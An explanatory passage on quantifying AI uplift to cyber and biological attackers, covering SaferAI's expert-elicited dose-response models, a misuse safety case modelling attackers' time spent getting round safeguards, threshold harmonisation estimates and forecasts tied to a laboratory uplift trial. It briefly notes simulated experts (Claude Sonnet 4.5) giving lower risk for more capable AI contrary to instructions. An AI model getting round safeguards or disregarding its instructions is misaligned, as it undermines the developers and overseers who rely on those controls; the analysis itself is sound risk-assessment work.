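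The dose is the hardest benchmark task that an AI system can complete. SaferAI used the benchmarks Cybench, which has 40 capture-the-flag challenges, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software vulnerabilities. The baseline is a world in which attackers have no AI, or AI too weak to solve the easiest task considered. This gives the scale a zero, but only by assuming that such weak AI makes no difference to attackers.

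An attack succeeds only if every step succeeds. Let pᵢ(B) be the chance of success at step i, given success at the step before, when the attacker's AI has reached benchmark level B. Leaving aside uncertainty about each value, the efficacy uplift (the success probability with AI divided by the baseline probability) is

[p₁(B) × p₂(B) × … × pₙ(B)] ÷ [p₁(0) × p₂(0) × … × pₙ(0)]

One of these probabilities is the chance that a ransomware gang gets into a small company's network through a flaw in its public website. SaferAI estimates the baseline from incident data, and a cybersecurity expert reviews it. Other experts then consider five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. For each one, they assume the gang's AI can solve that task and anything easier. They then give a best guess for the gang's chance of getting in, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true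 value lies within that range.

Suppose, using invented percentages, that the baseline is 50%, and an expert's best guess is 60% for the best AI of late 2025 and 75% for AI that can solve the hardest task. If nothing else changes, the efficacy uplift is 1.2 at the lower level and 1.5 at the higher. To include uncertainty, SaferAI fits a probability distribution to each answer, draws values at random and multiplies them. Each draw takes all its values from the same expert, so the final range reflects disagreement between experts instead of averaging it out.

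The expert has in effect drawn a dose-response curve with six points, one for the baseline and one for each of five levels of AI. A two-arm trial gives only two points, but five of the expert's six are opinions.

Nine of the 43 human experts SaferAI approached gave estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. They answered twice, with a group discussion in between. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five invented experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

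The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. Part of the reason may be that a probability cannot exceed 1. Some experts also seemed to judge their own uncertainty poorly. Experts far from the group average should give wider ranges if they know they are outliers, but the correlation between distance from the average and range width varied from 0.08 to 0.8. One expert gave an estimate only a third of the baseline, apparently by overlooking it, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI.

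In the scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their quantities were up to 70% lower. These gaps compounded, and the two groups' implied increases in total risk sometimes differed more than tenfold. The simulated experts also sometimes gave a lower risk for a more capable AI, contrary to their instructions.

Most of the published results rest on simulated experts alone. AI at the late 2025 level raised estimated total risk in seven of the nine scenarios. It lowered the estimates for espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which cut off the high values that had raised the baseline's average. SaferAI advises against using the exact numbers for decisions.

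SaferAI considers controlled uplift studies the ideal source for these estimates. It relied on experts instead because trials are expensive, cannot include national intelligence agencies and can test only existing AI. When SaferAI ran its simulations in October 2025, the best model had solved 55% of Cybench, but by July 2026 the top score was about 93%. The experts had already given estimates for that level, whereas measuring uplift there would have required a new trial.

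### Success as a function of time

An attacker's time can also serve as the dose. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how an AI developer could use a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence, to argue that its safeguards keep risk below a chosen threshold. The example covers novices with less than $30,000 who spend at least two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

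The response is the probability that an attempt succeeds after t weeks of work, which gives three curves: p_none(t) without the AI, p_pre(t) with the AI but no safeguards, and p_post(t) with both. If attackers make a attempts a year, each success does damage D, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to keep going, the uplift from the safeguarded AI is

U = a·D·∫ [p_post(t) − p_none(t)]·f(t) dt

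The paper's equation for risk without AI uses p_pre instead of p_none. This appears to be a misprint, since it contradicts the definitions and would make uplift zero or negative whenever safeguards slow attackers down.

Safeguards enter as lost time. If an attacker needs r answers from the AI, can use Q answers a week and spends E(r) weeks getting around the safeguards, then

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

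With safeguards, the attacker gets just as far but takes longer. Suppose safeguards make every attempt take 50% longer, so that 20 weeks of work becomes 30. Suppose also that half of attackers give up after 10 weeks and the other half after 30. The success rates might then be as follows.

| | Gives up after 10 weeks | Gives up after 30 weeks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1% | 4% | 2.5% |
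| AI without safeguards | 3% | 12% | 7.5% |
| AI with safeguards | 2% | 7% | 4.5% |

With ten attempts a year, the safeguarded AI adds 0.2 successful attacks a year, compared with 0.5 if it had no safeguards.

A trial could estimate p_none and p_pre by recording when participants in each arm succeed. The Active Site trial did this for its laboratory tasks, and its models had no safety classifiers, so its AI arm is close to the condition for p_pre. Comparing success times would use more of the data than comparing final success rates. It would also suit the probit method, with log time as the dose. If AI makes everyone twice as fast, the probit curve shifts by the same amount at every duration, just as it would for a poison that is twice as potent.

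But the Active Site trial lasted only eight weeks. In the example, three quarters of the uplift comes from attackers who continue for 30 weeks, so a modeller would have to extend both curves far beyond the data. A trial also cannot supply the other inputs. Clymer and colleagues would ask experts to estimate the number of attempts, the damage and the time attackers are willing to spend. They would measure E(r) by hiring a red team to try to defeat the safeguards.

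The formula also uses the same number of attempts with and without AI, so it leaves out anyone whom AI encourages to try. In addition, p_post can fall below p_none. If safeguards waste enough of an attacker's time, the AI appears to reduce risk, although a sensible attacker would stop using it. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can choose cautious versions of all of them. They call the whole a "toy model" with very uncertain inputs.

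Risk models use uplift evidence mainly to work out how quickly a developer must react. In one simulation with example inputs, someone discovers a method that defeats all the safeguards, and risk takes three months to cross the threshold. A developer that could fix the problem or restrict access within a month would act before risk reached that level. The three-month figure depends directly on how fast p_pre rises, which a trial could check.

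### Success rates by type of attacker

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) try to put different AI companies' danger thresholds on a common scale. For cyberattacks, they divide attackers into five tiers, from unskilled attackers to national agencies, and estimate how much yearly harm public access to Claude Mythos Preview would add. The dose is the capability of a specific model, and the response is the success rate of the extra attempts that AI makes possible.

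| Tier and type of attack | Success rate without AI | Success rate of extra attempts with AI | Source of the rate with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: stealing passwords by email | 10% | 12% | Assumption |
| 2: ransomware against small companies | 20% | 30% | Assumption |
| 3: ransomware against large companies | 50% | 60% | Test of an AI agent |
| 4: unknown software flaws, well-defended targets | 20% | 1% | Assumption |
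| 5: disrupting critical infrastructure | 10% | 0.2% | Assumption |

The rates fall in the top two tiers because Anterola and colleagues expect AI to attract less skilled people to very difficult attacks, and expect most of them to fail.

Only the 60% was measured. Mythos Preview, working as an agent, completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network in six of ten runs. AISI had earlier reported three in ten. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for the 60% is 26% to 88%. Each run also had a budget of 100 million tokens, and the success rate rises with the budget.

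For ransomware against large companies, the calculation starts from 50,000 attempts a year without AI and $4 million of harm per success. AI adds 10% more attempts, so the extra harm is

0.10 × 50,000 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion

Sampling error in the 60% alone would allow anything from about $5 billion to $18 billion.

A bigger problem is that the 60% describes an agent working alone, while the 50% describes human criminals. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed two of ten runs, so the calculation uses a success rate of 20%, well below the rate assumed for criminals with no AI. It uses zero for a model that completes no runs, even though a criminal could still benefit from a model that cannot carry out a whole attack alone.

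The formula also counts only extra attempts. If AI also raised the success rate of the existing 50,000 attempts from 50% to 60%, that would add $20 billion, more than the $12 billion already in the total.

Anterola and colleagues also take success rates for the separate steps of an attack from SaferAI's ransomware scenario and multiply them. This gives 8.4%, about a seventh of the 60% from the agent test. They use the higher figure and leave the gap unresolved. Differences between the scenarios may explain part of the gap, and if SaferAI's figures describe attackers without AI, part of it would be uplift.

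The choice has little effect on their main conclusion. Using 8.4% for the third tier would lower the total from $67.9 billion to about $52 billion, still far above the $1 billion they use as a reference point for catastrophic harm. Almost three quarters of the total comes from the two lowest tiers, where the success rates, the number of extra attempts and the division of existing harm are all assumptions. A trial that measured how much AI helps ordinary criminals with common attacks would therefore test more of the total than another run of the network simulation. The estimate also leaves out AI's benefit to defenders.

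Their proposed threshold does not depend on the dollar figures. A company would have to add safeguards once the lower end of an exact confidence interval for its model's rate of completing the simulated attack exceeded zero. They intend this rule to prevent a single lucky run from deciding the outcome, but one success is always enough to trigger it. Even one success in ten runs gives a lower limit of about 0.25%.

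For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet set a defensible number. Researchers can estimate a baseline for cyberattacks from records of past attacks, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there is almost no data. Anterola and colleagues suggest that a future threshold could apply when experts' estimates imply that AI at least doubles the chance of success, with most of the gain in the practical stages that now hold attackers back. They do not cite the Active Site trial, whose tasks are relevant to some of those stages. Its results could have given experts a starting point for their estimates, though not a probability for a whole attack.

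### From a trial result to an outbreak forecast

In a Forecasting Research Institute study, Parry and colleagues used a trial's result as the dose. They asked forecasters to imagine that researchers repeated the Active Site trial in 2026 with newer models but the same design, tasks and sample size. The forecasters then assumed a particular result and estimated the risk of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does at least $1 trillion of damage. "Human-caused" included laboratory accidents as well as deliberate attacks.

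| Assumed success rate in the AI arm | Median forecast of a large outbreak in 2028 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

If 25% of the AI arm succeeded, compared with 5% of the control arm, the fivefold uplift would correspond to slightly more than a doubling of the forecast risk. On the probit scale, the three points lie close to a straight line, with each 1-unit rise in the trial's success rate corresponding to a rise of about 0.3 units in the outbreak forecast. But a straight line through the percentages fits about as well, and we can't tell from three rounded medians which line is right.

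The slope should be shallow, because many things besides laboratory skill determine whether an outbreak happens. Respondents thought success in the trial was strongly related to the ability to construct an influenza virus, but more weakly related to an outbreak. Including accidents in the total risk could also hide a larger effect on deliberate attacks. If accidents that AI does not affect make up half of the 0.3%, the risk from attacks would rise from 0.15% to 0.55%, almost fourfold.

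The curve's slope combines the effect of help from the tested models with predictions about later ones. A forecaster who learns that novices did well in 2026 may reasonably raise a forecast partly because the result suggests that AI is improving faster than expected and will be more dangerous by 2028.

The respondents' forecasts of the risk varied far more from person to person than with the assumed trial result. In the first survey, before they knew the Active Site results, the middle half of their forecasts for 2028 ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The forecasts were much closer together in the second survey. By then, respondents had seen both the trial's results and one another's answers, so the narrower range may partly reflect a wish to agree.

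The second survey also showed how people responded to a real result, which was much lower than most had expected. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their outbreak forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median outbreak forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The median prediction for the result had been roughly 25%, and the result was roughly 5%. On the hypothetical curve, a fall from 25% to 5% would more than halve the risk, so people may have reacted less to the evidence than their hypothetical answers implied. This comparison is uncertain because of rounding and because the hypothetical question concerned newer models.

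### What a new trial would change

The approaches leave different places for trial data.

| Approach | Dose | Response | Main source of numbers | What a trial could replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI's cyber models | Hardest benchmark task the AI can solve | Attackers, attempts, success and damage | Human and simulated experts | Success probability for the models tested |
| Clymer and colleagues | Attacker's time | Success of an attempt | Experts and safeguard tests | Curves with and without AI, up to the length of the trial |
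| Anterola and colleagues | Capability of a specific model | Success of extra attempts | Assumptions and one agent test | Success rates for low-skill attackers |
| Parry and colleagues | Result of a repeated trial | Large outbreak in 2028 | Forecasters | The assumed result, but not its link to an outbreak |

Suppose a new trial found that 5% of participants succeeded without AI and 25% succeeded with it. Parry and colleagues' respondents have already said what they would conclude from such a result. In SaferAI's models, the result would apply only to steps that resemble the trial's task, at the benchmark level of the models tested. Experts would still have to estimate the curve at every other level, though having one known point should make that easier. Clymer and colleagues would also need to know when each participant succeeded, because the same final rates could come from very different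 curves of success over time.

This result would not inform any of the approaches' estimates of how many people attempt attacks or how much damage those attacks do. If a modeller's estimate of the number of attackers is uncertain by a factor of ten, a more precise success rate will barely narrow the estimate of total harm.

### Do the experts agree with the trials?

The forecasts overestimated uplift in the Active Site trial, which provides the clearest comparison. One trial is not enough to show that experts usually overestimate uplift. But forecasters with quite different kinds of expertise made this error, so adding more experts of the same kinds might not have corrected it.

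The cyber evidence does not allow such a direct test, because SaferAI's human experts considered a gang of about ten professionals with a budget of around $1 million, while RAND tested individuals, many of them novices, on practice challenges. In SaferAI's models, getting into a network is among the steps where AI helps most, which loosely agrees with RAND's finding that AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Neither found a clear pattern in whether AI gives more help to less skilled or more skilled attackers. This agreement is weak confirmation, since SaferAI's conclusions here come mainly from simulated experts.

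Anterola and colleagues use an agent's success rate in place of a person's, and RAND's re-test shows the risk of doing so. On the harder attack chains, the agents' rate would have been off by nearly 100 percentage points as an estimate for people with chatbots.

### Using judgment until better data arrive

Supporters of expert estimates argue that developers have to make release decisions now, and will rely on somebody's judgment whether or not anyone writes it down. Writing the estimates down as numbers lets critics find the exact step they dispute. Experts can also estimate things that no trial measures, such as how many people will attempt an attack. SaferAI points out that the nuclear industry has long relied on expert estimates where data are scarce.

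The main argument against chaining estimates is that the result can look more reliable than any of the estimates behind it. If experts overestimate the chance of success at each of seven steps by 10%, they overestimate the chance of the whole attack by 95%. Cautious assumptions compound in the same way. Clymer and colleagues recommend them where evidence is weak, but warn that an evaluation with too many may raise false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily. Researchers also reuse estimates from other models, as Anterola and colleagues did with SaferAI's, and agreement between models that share inputs is not independent evidence.

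A modeller can use Bayesian statistics to combine expert forecasts with trial results, giving more weight to whichever is more certain. Suppose the modeller starts with the probit shift of 0.56 implied by the forecasts for the Active Site trial, and gives it a standard error of 0.4. Adding the trial's result, −0.12 with a standard error of 0.325, produces a combined shift of 0.15. From a baseline of 6.6%, that shift means about 9% of people would complete the core tasks with AI. A modeller who trusted the forecasters more, and gave their estimate a standard error of 0.2, would get a shift of 0.37 and a success rate of about 13%.

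Both calculations use the same trial data, so their results differ only because of how much the modeller trusts the forecasters. Comparing forecasts with trial results would help show how much trust is justified, but so far this has been done for only one laboratory trial.
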